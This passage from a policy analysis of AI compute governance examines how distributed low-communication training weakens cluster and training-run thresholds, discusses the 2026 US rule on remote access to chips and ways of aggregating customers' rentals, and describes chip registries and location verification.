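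Distance can add little delay to training if engineers use data parallelism between sites and keep tensor parallelism within each site. Light takes about 5.6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles through fibre. Data parallelism needs only one exchange per step, so a few such delays hardly matter in a step that lasts a second or more. Tensor parallelism between sites would require 400 exchanges for a 100-layer model, which would add more than two seconds to every piece of the batch.

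The link between sites can also be slow relative to the number of chips. WhiteFibre's 136 terabits per second would give only 340 chips a full 400-gigabit connection each. But the chips at each site can combine their gradients first, so only one combined set has to cross the link. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, that set is 2 terabytes, which the link could carry in about 0.12 seconds.

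Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that companies could go much further. Its example, summarised in Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), joins 23 large data centers with 4,800 kilometres of fibre and draws 10 gigawatts in total, about ten times the capacity of New Carlisle. None of this is meant to avoid regulation, but Executive Order 14110 would have counted the 23 sites separately. A rule could count linked sites together if it had a workable legal definition of "linked".

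### Sending updates less often

Fast fibre leaves the training method unchanged. Low-communication training changes the method, so that groups of chips exchange updates only occasionally. The best-known version is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers introduced in 2023. It works like this:

1. Every group of chips starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its own copy on its own share of the data for a set number of steps, without contacting the others. These are the local steps.
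3. Each group calculates how much every parameter has changed since the last exchange.
4. The groups average their changes.
5. They apply the average to the shared model, and each group starts again from the result.

In step 5, the method also carries over part of the previous updates, a technique called momentum. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, notes that this gives a much better model than simply averaging the copies.

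Total traffic falls in proportion to the number of local steps, so groups that exchange changes every 30 steps instead of every step send one thirtieth as much data. This alone does not lower peak traffic, because each group still sends its whole update at once. Later versions of DiLoCo lower the peak by sending different parts of the model at different times, and the chips keep training while the data is in transit.

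Groups can also compress what they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, did both when they trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. The participant saved what it left out and added it to the next round's changes, so small changes were delayed instead of lost.

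The size of one compressed update is therefore:

72.7 billion ÷ 64 × 14 bits = 15.9 billion bits, or about 2 gigabytes

An uncompressed update would be 291 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. Covenant-72B's participants did 30 local steps per round. With an upload speed of 1 gigabit per second, the options compare as follows:

| What a participant sends during 30 steps | Data | Upload time |
|---|---|---|
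| All changes, after every step | 8,724 GB | 19 hours |
| All changes, once | 291 GB | 39 minutes |
| Compressed changes, once | 2 GB | 16 seconds |

Computing those 30 steps takes much longer than 16 seconds. Each participant processed about 390,000 tokens per step, or 11.8 million per round, so a round needed 6 × 72.7 billion × 11.8 million operations, or 5.1 × 10^18. Eight Blackwell chips at 40% utilisation would take about 11 minutes to perform them. Each participant also has to download everyone else's changes. The download gets larger and slower as more people join, reaching about 38 gigabytes with 20 participants. Even so, the run spent 94.5% of its time computing, according to Rahman.

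A 2-gigabyte upload spread over 11 minutes averages about 25 megabits per second. That is a thousandth of MIRI's threshold, and many home connections are fast enough for it. A bandwidth threshold low enough to cover such an upload would also cover much ordinary internet traffic.

### How good are the results?

Covenant-72B is the largest published run of this kind over the internet. The table compares it with two earlier internet runs and two models trained in single clusters. The FLOP figures come from the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

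| Model | Where | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

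Covenant-72B did slightly better on MMLU than both models trained in single clusters, and its training used less computation. It did worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. It scored 80.6% there, against 84.3% for Llama 2. Lidin and colleagues point out that the models also differ in their data and training recipes, so the table can't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and developers have since become better at selecting data. The comparison does show that low-communication training can produce a decent model at this size, which was an open question two years earlier.

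Training in separate groups loses some efficiency because the groups' copies of the model drift apart, and more local steps make the drift worse. Rahman estimates from a fit to published experiments that 50 local steps would waste about 9% of the computation for a 250-billion-parameter model. Averaging many copies can waste far more, because each copy has learned from different data and the average may be worse than any of them.

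Both losses shrink as models grow. The main evidence is a 2025 scaling study of DiLoCo by Charles and colleagues, who tested models of up to 10 billion parameters. They found that the method's results improved predictably with model size, and that a well-tuned version could beat ordinary data parallelism. But 10 billion parameters is less than a hundredth of the size of the largest models, so the 9% figure is an extrapolation.

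Google is interested in low-communication training for a different reason, as a way to cope with broken chips. In ordinary training, one failure can stop the whole cluster. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure about every 13 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo* divides the chips into groups that never wait for one another. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, and a group that breaks down catches up later.

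The Google team simulated these failures and measured the share of time that the cluster spent on useful work:

| Chips | One group | 16 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 96% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 86% |

The single group in this comparison could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Without that ability, it did useful work only 18% of the time at 2.4 million chips. The team's real experiments used thousands of chips, not millions, and produced models about as good as those from ordinary training. If the simulated gains also occur at full scale, companies with excellent networks will have a reason to adopt the method too. Rules based on the assumption that a training run needs one tightly connected machine would then be out of date even for the largest developers.

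So far, training over the internet has used far less compute than the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5, about 140 times as much as was used to train Covenant-72B over the internet. The largest runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. Rahman's modelling suggests that training divided among small clusters could nonetheless exceed existing compute thresholds, at extra cost.

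### Limits on memory and on smaller clusters

MIRI's draft agreement relies on small clusters being too slow to train a dangerous model alone. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers what to do if many small clusters could train one together. One response is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed.

A memory limit works because each group in low-communication training normally must hold a complete copy of the model. Splitting the model between groups would require them to exchange results during every step, which the method is meant to avoid. A group of 16 H100s has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which limits the model to about 80 billion parameters. Adding more groups of the same size speeds up training but doesn't raise that limit.

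A limit on speed doesn't do this reliably, because chips vary so much in memory. For the same TPP, H20s have eight times as much memory as H100s. Two clusters with the same total TPP could therefore train models of very different sizes.

Memory especially constrains mixture-of-experts models, because a cluster has to store every expert. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes training one with 535 billion parameters, about 23 billion of which are active for each token. Its parameters, gradients and running averages take up almost 8.6 terabytes, which would fill 107 H100s even without the intermediate results.

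The memory limit would not stop a developer from training a small model for a very long time. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. For 80 billion parameters, that means 1.6 trillion tokens and 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Using 10^25 FLOP on the same model would take 21 trillion tokens, 13 times the recommended number. The model would keep improving, but the limit would reduce how much the developer gains from that computation, because a larger model would improve more with the same FLOP.

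Regulators would also have to decide which memory counts. Covenant-72B's participants moved part of their training data off the chips when they did not need it. Ordinary server memory is slower, but it is cheap and every computer has it, so a rule that counted it would cover many machines that have nothing to do with AI.

Companies that only run models need memory too. The parameters of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte, according to Barnett, so such a model would just fit within a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, with little memory left for users' requests. Training needs perhaps 8 to 16 times as much memory per parameter as running a finished model, so regulators have some scope to restrict training without restricting the running of finished models, though how much depends on the number format.

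Barnett also suggests lowering the size at which a cluster comes under monitoring. MIRI's existing limit of 16 H100-equivalents would already have covered every participant in the Covenant-72B run, since each had at least eight B200s, equivalent to about 20 H100s. If the limit were halved, a developer would need at least twice as many unmonitored groups to reach the same total speed, and would lose more efficiency in averaging their results. But inspectors would have many more places to find and visit, most of them harmless, and Barnett acknowledges that monitoring would become harder and more intrusive.

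Scher and Thiergart (2024) anticipated this problem in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Several sites with 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together, so it may not be safe to exempt data centers that are too small to do so alone, though that would be convenient. One idea they find promising is to restrict the links instead of the chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections and a very slow external one, enough to send out text but not gradients.

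Compression has made this harder since they wrote. Ordinary gradients for a model like Covenant-72B run to hundreds of gigabytes per step, far too much to be mistaken for text. With compression, the average falls to 25 megabits per second, which is much closer to what a busy text service might send. The restriction could still work for groups whose users need very little output, but regulators would have to set the limit far lower than the 2024 figures suggested. The regime that Barnett describes also restricts research into distributed training, partly because each improvement makes limits like these less effective.

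### Limits on the training run

A rule can avoid having to define where a cluster ends by counting the computation that goes into one model. Three thresholds that work this way are in force or under discussion.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Safety evaluations and adversarial testing |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million for violations |

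Each threshold is ten times the one below it. DeepSeek reported 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, so MIRI's draft would have banned it. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold. Epoch AI estimates that even GPT-5 is below California's. Covenant-72B is below all three, though MIRI's draft would have required approval for it.

Unlike a chip limit, a run threshold can also vary with the kind of model. Executive Order 14110 lowered its reporting threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. MIRI's draft has a separate limit of 10^23 for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose.

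Total training compute depends only on the number of parameters and tokens, so the type and location of the chips make no difference to it. Covenant-72B would have taken the same 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP on H100s in Ohio, Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia or a mixture of the two. Training on the 1,000 chips with a TPP of 1,500 that no export rule covers would count in the same way. At 40% utilisation, they perform about 3.8 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would reach MIRI's limit in ten months and the European threshold in a little over eight years. A threshold on total training compute is therefore the only kind that completely removes the advantage of splitting hardware into smaller pieces or moving it.

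The weakness of using total training compute is that outsiders can't see it. A satellite image may show how large a data center is, but not how many tokens a model has learned from, or whether the chips were training one model or twenty. The developer knows the total because its engineers have to choose the number of parameters and tokens before training starts. DeepSeek and Meta published the figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, but Epoch AI had to estimate them for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

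A regulator could independently estimate a run's compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, utilisation and hours of use. This again relies on the operator's logs, and utilisation alone can vary by a factor of two. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which data centers keep registries of what their chips do and show that too few chip-hours are left for a forbidden run. That requires someone to know where the chips are, so in practice a threshold on training runs also needs rules on hardware.

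A compute threshold also needs a developer who can be held responsible. In the Covenant-72B run, participants could join and leave freely, and a blockchain system scored and rewarded their work. No participant did all of the run's 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP alone. Covenant AI organised the run and published the model, so a government could have held it responsible. Anonymous organisers would be harder to hold responsible.

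### What counts towards the total?

Pistillo and colleagues explain that there is no standard way to measure training computation. Most published estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of general text. They leave out test runs and everything the developer does to the model afterwards.

The European Union's AI Act is broader. It counts the cumulative computation for all activities and methods that are meant to improve the model before its release, and names pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as examples. (Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for use in training.)

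This wording can determine whether a model is above the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, partly on 2 trillion tokens that the developer generated with an older model of 500 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the synthetic data took about 2 × 500 billion × 2 trillion, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning adds 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

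| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | 9.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data | 1.15 × 10^25 | Yes |

Counting all three keeps developers from staying under the threshold simply by moving work from pre-training to another stage. But it complicates the records, because developers often generate much more text than they use and may train several models on the same text. The phrase "prior to deployment" is also ambiguous when a company keeps improving a model after releasing it.

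Distillation is harder to classify. In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one, often by having the stronger model write the training text. Producing that text fits the Act's description of synthetic data generation. But much of the new model's ability comes from the computation used to train the stronger model, which the Act's examples don't mention. If the older model in the example had taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, counting that computation would raise the total from 1.15 × 10^25 to 6.15 × 10^25.

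There are good reasons to leave the older model's training computation out of the new model's total. If it were included, totals would grow with each generation, and a small model trained on a few pages of another model's text could end up above the threshold. The new developer also might not know the older model's total, particularly if that model belonged to another company. The drawback of leaving it out is that a distilled model can be considerably more capable than one would expect from its own training total.

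California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new model if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and as a derivative of the original if it used less. This would have spared companies making small changes from having to account for the original developer's work, but very few fine-tuning jobs come close to 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

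### Computation after release

A more basic objection to run thresholds is that developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it run for longer, and this computation doesn't count towards the training total. Pistillo and colleagues note that answering one request takes far less computation than a training run, but that the total for all requests to a widely used model can eventually exceed its training computation by several orders of magnitude.

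Part of this objection is only about which computation the rule counts. The European wording seems to include the computation a model uses to generate text during its own training, because that text is used to improve the model before release. The more serious difficulty is that a model trained just below the threshold might match one trained above it if its owner lets it run long enough.

Barnett thinks that dangerous amounts of such computation may be possible only on large clusters, which would already be monitored in the regime he describes. That may not hold if the work can be spread across sites, and inference is easier to spread than training because copies of a finished model need little contact with one another. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. For this reason, Barnett wants governments to prevent the training of dangerous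 models rather than try to control their use later.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a given model, which weakens run thresholds as well as cluster limits. The earlier cluster example assumed that this compute falls by a factor of 3 a year, but it may fall much faster. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. After two years, a model that once took 10^25 FLOP to train would take about 10^24 at the slowest rate and less than 3 × 10^21 at the fastest. At the slowest rate, the threshold would need to be a ninth as high to cover the same model. At the fastest, the 1,000 small chips could train it in about a day.

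## Can a limit follow the facility, its owner or its customer?

Outsiders can rarely see how much computation went into a model, but a cloud company knows how many chips each customer rents because it bills for them. A US rule in force since November 19, 2026 relies on this. It limits how much computing power data centers abroad can supply, without a licence, to companies from China and certain other countries.

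Earlier export rules covered buying chips but mostly not renting them. In January 2009 and again in 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that its rules did not apply to supplying computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import H100s could therefore rent thousands of them in another country.

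The new rule, section 744.24 of the export regulations, puts a condition on the chips rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. Anyone who exports controlled chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if the chips will go into a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP to the listed customers. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

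Because the condition applies to exported chips, data centers inside the United States seem to fall outside it. Nobody has exported their chips.

### What 12 million TPP can do

The threshold equals about 758 H100s, so a 95th DGX H100 server would push the total over it. Four NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 racks total 11.5 million TPP, and a fifth rack would exceed the threshold.

In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, they would take about four months to do the computation DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3, and seven years to do the computation Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. So without anyone needing a licence, a listed customer can train a fairly large model, but not one of the largest.

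In the introduction to its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says it also wants to restrict the running of advanced models. The threshold is much looser for this use. If one copy of a very large open model takes up 16 H100s, a customer could run 47 copies and stay below the limit.

Renting is still easier than buying. A company with a Chinese parent, wherever it is located, needs a licence to receive even one controlled chip. It can rent up to 12 million TPP without a licence. Above that, the bureau reviews applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that applies to chips for its subsidiaries abroad.

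### The conditions

The licence requirement depends first on what the exporter knows. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. Under the rule, chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centers should also investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in the listed countries.

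The second condition is that the computing power comes from one data center or several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The earlier definitions of a cluster set minimum speeds of 100, 300 and 25 gigabits per second, but this one sets none, so an operator cannot avoid it by slowing the links slightly.

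The definition's scope is less clear. A large cloud company routinely moves jobs between sites and keeps copies of customers' data in several places, so much of its network could count as one facility. Two sites that only train one model together clearly share resources. It is arguable whether they also balance workloads and replicate data, although under data parallelism each site holds a copy of the model. If the definition requires a link to serve all three purposes, operators will have an incentive to design networks whose links serve only two.

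Third, the rule assigns the customer's nationality by headquarters and ultimate parent, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore still counts as Chinese. This test is older than the limit on renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that it has applied to exports of the chips themselves since November 17, 2023.

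The test can also give odd results. The carmaker Volvo has its headquarters in Sweden, but the Chinese company Geely owns most of it. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) criticised an earlier rule with the same test, using the example that Volvo would have counted as Chinese. Conversely, a company that has no parent in a listed country and is 40% owned by Chinese investors could count as non-Chinese even if it did all its work for a Chinese partner. The new rule partly covers such cases, because it applies to computing power supplied "to or for" a listed company, directly or indirectly.

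The rule also applies after the sale. A chip seller may not know who will rent the chips two years later. If a data center starts to supply listed customers above the threshold, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must then get a licence. Morrison Foerster points out that this holds even for someone who had no part in the original sale. US export law treats a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, so a chip can need a licence even if it hasn't moved. The rule also covers chips in foreign-made servers, because it withdraws the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content.

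Data centers that were already above the threshold when the bureau published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". These would affect the next chips they want to buy, which is a serious threat to a company that has to replace its hardware every few years.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products for shoppers or videos for social media users. This helps Chinese internet companies with many foreign users. But the same chips can usually train a language model, so the exemption depends on what the customer is running, which is much harder to verify than how many chips it rents.

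### What does the rule add up?

Suppose a data center in Malaysia has 6,000 H100s. It rents 500 to one Chinese company, 400 to a second, unrelated one, and the rest to European companies. There are three totals that an official could compare with the threshold:

| What the official adds up | Total TPP | Above 12 million? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole site | 95.04 million | Yes |
| All listed customers together | 14.26 million | Yes |
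| Each listed customer separately | 7.92 million and 6.34 million | No |

The threshold applies only to the compute a data center supplies to listed customers, so a site with 100,000 H100s can stay below it while a site with 800 exceeds it.

The choice between the other two is unclear. The Bureau of Industry and Security's introduction to the rule refers to supplying "an entity" in one place and "companies" in others. Wiley says the threshold applies to an entity, while Morrison Foerster says it applies to companies.

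If the threshold applies to each customer separately, a hundred unrelated Chinese companies could each rent 11 million TPP at one site, equivalent to about 69,000 H100s in total. If it applies to all customers together, a small company that wants ten chips could push the site over the limit because of what others have rented. Adding up TPP by ultimate parent company would be a reasonable compromise. It would count a group's subsidiaries together, which might well be working on the same model, and unrelated companies separately.

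Although the threshold counts only the listed customers' share, the licence requirement, read literally, seems to cover any controlled chips destined for a data center above the threshold, including chips for other customers. If the Malaysian operator were above it, even a replacement chip for a European customer would need a licence. This may be why Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves listed customers from the rest. Housing it in a separate, unlinked building would keep the other sites free of the requirement.

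TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A listed customer exceeds it by renting 800 H100s for one afternoon but not by renting 750 for ten years.

A listed customer can also divide its business among suppliers. If it rents 11 million TPP from each of ten unrelated cloud companies, it has 110 million TPP, or about 6,900 H100s, and no supplier is above the threshold. At 40% utilisation, these chips could perform GPT-5's estimated training computation in about nine months. Low-communication training across the ten sites would take somewhat longer, but it would not need fast links between them. The sites might count as "linked" if the customer connected them itself, but the suppliers could not easily tell.

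One supplier could do much the same with ten unlinked data centers. The definition depends on how the sites work together, and common ownership alone does not seem to satisfy it.

### Complaints about the rule

Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the bureau's announcement. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen the bureau release a rule it had not written.

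The government also issued the rule without first asking for comments, Johnson reports. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, but they already have to comply. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the aggregation method as key issues to raise. It also says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. Operators who relied on the bureau's 2009 and 2014 opinions have an obvious reason to contest those assertions.

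Other governments may object more to a second part of the rule. Exporters now need a licence to send even one controlled AI chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau thinks chips are likely to be diverted to China. They are exempt if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and they file certain reports, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can buy chips without the wait for a licence that its Malaysian competitors face.

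The bureau also warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It lists possible consequences, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. Thailand is a US treaty ally, and Singapore is a close military partner. A rule that counts compute by customer depends on help from the countries that host the data centers, and threats may be a poor way to get it.

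### Allocations for countries and companies

The United States had already tried to limit the total held by each chip holder. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three groups: the United States and 18 close allies could buy chips fairly freely, arms-embargoed countries such as China were almost completely excluded, and most other countries received a fixed allocation.

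Harithas (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared the groups to classes on a train, where a country in the middle group could upgrade to business class but never to first class.

The allocation was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, and the bureau could double it for a government that committed to protecting the chips, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that a company outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. A company could also apply for approval as a "national validated end user", which had a much higher limit of about 320,000 advanced chips over two years, according to a White House fact sheet.

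| Holder | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, without a licence | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| One country in the middle group | 790 million for three years | 50,000 |
| The same country, with security commitments | 1.58 billion for three years | 100,000 |
| One approved national company | About 5.1 billion over two years | 320,000 |

The country limits did not depend on a country's size, so India and Iceland had the same allocation. The limits could also leave out many of the chips in a country. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, notes that chips did not count towards a country's allocation if the buyer was a "universal validated end user", a status open to approved companies from the United States and its closest allies. If an approved American cloud company had built a data center with 40,000 H100s in India, India would still have had its full allocation.

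Small purchases did not count toward a country's three-year allocation either, so thirty buyers in one country could together have received 807 million TPP in a single year, more than the whole allocation. The rule relied largely on buyers to track their own purchases. Each had to certify that it was eligible and tell the bureau when it reached its yearly limit, and any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more needed advance notice, according to a summary on JD Supra.

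A limit per buyer gives companies a reason to create more buyers. To address this, the rule tied large companies' eligibility to the headquarters of their ultimate parent, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's questions and answers. The bureau also promised to track how much of each country's allocation remained. But counting deliveries cannot establish who uses the chips once a cloud company has installed them, so the rule needed separate provisions on cloud access.

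SemiAnalysis objected to those provisions. It argued that cloud companies would have to track what customers did on clusters of 10,000 chips or more to make sure nobody was training a leading model for a Chinese company. That would conflict with customers' confidentiality and with "confidential computing", which encrypts a customer's work so that even the cloud company cannot read it.

The allocations had no practical effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it. A few parts survive, including an exception that lets manufacturers receive chips to develop, produce or store them.

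In early 2026 the government drafted, then withdrew, another system based on quantity, with tiers at about 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. Tiers like these are easy to understand, but because they count chips instead of TPP, they treat a thousand H20s, with a combined TPP of about 2.4 million, the same as a thousand Blackwell chips, with about 40 million. This encourages buyers to get the strongest chips available, whereas a per-chip performance limit encourages them to get many weaker ones. A limit on total TPP avoids both incentives, at least in principle. The January 2026 cap on exports to China uses TPP, but it applies to each product separately.

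### How banks add up cash

None of these rules covers the total that one customer rents from several cloud companies. Banking law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, and a customer might try to avoid a report by splitting the cash into smaller deposits.

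Section 1010.313 of the Treasury's regulations requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank counts transactions at all its branches in the country but adds up deposits and withdrawals separately.

Suppose a shop's owner deposits $6,000 in the morning, and an employee deposits $5,000 for the shop at another branch in the afternoon. The bank must report $11,000 if it knows that both deposits are for the shop. If the owner instead deposits $6,000 and withdraws $5,000, the bank doesn't have to report either transaction.

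The bank also reports nothing if the employee takes the $5,000 to a different bank, because neither bank can see the other's accounts and neither amount needs a report by itself. The law instead makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, whether at one bank or several. Banks must also report suspicious activity, which can involve smaller amounts.

FinCEN told banks in 2012 guidance to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if one person owns them all. A bank should add their transactions together if it finds that they are not really separate, for example because they share employees and pay each other's bills. This rule is closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention's test of operational control than to the ultimate-parent test in export law.

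| | Cash reports | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Dollars in cash | TPP supplied to listed customers |
| Period | One business day | None |
| Several sites of one supplier | All US branches together | Together only if linked |
| Several suppliers | Separate | Separate, unless their sites are linked |
| Businesses with one owner | Together if not run independently | Same nationality, but unclear whether they add up |

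### Adding up one customer's rentals

The bank rule is a good model for a single cloud company, which could add up everything that it supplies to one customer at all its sites. To add up rentals from several companies, a regulator would have to go further than banking law does. It might work like this:

1. Each cloud company identifies the ultimate parent of every large customer.
2. It reports the parent's name, the TPP rented and the dates to one central office.
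3. The office adds up the reports for each parent.
4. If the total is above the threshold, the office tells the suppliers that they need a licence.

The reporting threshold would have to be much lower than the licensing threshold. If a customer rents 3 million TPP from each of five suppliers, its total is 15 million, but no supplier would report it if reporting began at 12 million. If reporting began at 1 million TPP, or about 63 H100s, all five would report it. A customer could then avoid being reported only by renting less than 1 million from each supplier, and it would need at least 13 suppliers to exceed 12 million in total. An even lower reporting threshold would make that harder but produce more reports about harmless customers.

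The regulator would also need to measure use over a common period. A customer could rent 11 million TPP from one company every morning and another 11 million from a second every afternoon. It would never have more than 11 million at once, but it would get twice the computation that either company could see. For training, the total over several weeks matters more than the peak, so it would be better to report TPP multiplied by hours. A customer that used exactly 12 million TPP for 30 days would reach 8.64 billion TPP-hours, and the regulator could compare any mixture of rentals with that figure.

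Many customers would still object. The amount of computing power a company rents can be a trade secret, because a sudden increase may reveal that it is about to train a new model. Letting cloud companies exchange this information directly would be risky, since they compete for the same customers and some develop AI models themselves. A US law protects banks from being sued for sharing information with one another about suspected money laundering, but it does not cover reports about rented chips. A central office would avoid most direct sharing, but it would hold a list of the computing plans of many of the world's AI companies, which would be valuable to spies.

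Even so, counting rented capacity is less intrusive than regulating what customers do with it. A cloud company already needs to know who is paying and for how many chips, and it can report both without reading the customer's data, so customers could still use confidential computing. The recommender exemption raises a bigger privacy problem, because a supplier has to learn something about the customer's work to know whether the exemption applies.

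The number of reports should be manageable too. US banks file about 20 million cash reports a year, and far fewer customers rent 63 H100s than deposit $10,000 in cash. Tracing ultimate parents would be hardest for small cloud companies, which have fewer lawyers and may not have asked about ownership before.

The largest difficulty is that the suppliers are in many countries. The cash rule applies to banks operating in the United States, which deal with one regulator. A Malaysian cloud company, however, would have to send its customers' business records to a foreign government. Its own government could forbid this, or could insist on collecting the reports itself and passing on only totals above the threshold. The second arrangement would keep more customer information private, but Malaysia and Singapore would then have to share their figures with each other, because a customer with 8 million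 TPP in each country would be below the threshold in both.

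## How could anyone check the count?

A cloud company could report the wrong number of chips to a regulator, by mistake or on purpose, and the regulator would need independent evidence to notice. The evidence available depends on what is being counted. Manufacturers have records of the chips they sell, and satellites can photograph a data center, but neither the records nor the photographs show which chips work together or what they are computing.

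### Following chips from the factory

Chips are the easiest unit to trace because so few companies make them. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than hoping to detect secret data centers, which may be hard to find. Inspectors would locate each chip once, for example at the factory, and track it from then on.

One option Sastry and colleagues discuss is an international registry of AI chips. In a simple version, the manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number, model and first buyer, and every later owner would report if the chip was sold, moved or destroyed. An official could then add up the TPP of all the chips one owner has, no matter who sold them. If the registry covered small chips, a buyer who collected 170 of them in 17 purchases would be listed as the owner of all 170.

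A registry could handle the number of chips. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to make about 5.9 million in 2026, while American states keep records of more than 250 million motor vehicles. The harder problem is that a registry contains only what companies enter. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, made chips for Huawei in breach of US rules. According to the legal affairs website Lawfare, this came to light only after an independent research firm, TechInsights, examined a Huawei chip that appeared to come from TSMC. By then, millions of chips had gone to China.

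Records also don't show where chips go after the first sale. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" to China. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing NVIDIA's chips, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). And an American registry would leave out Huawei's chips unless China agreed to share its factories' records.

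### What a signal's delay can prove

A location check gets its evidence from the chip instead of the owner's paperwork:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. This gives an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server:

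maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

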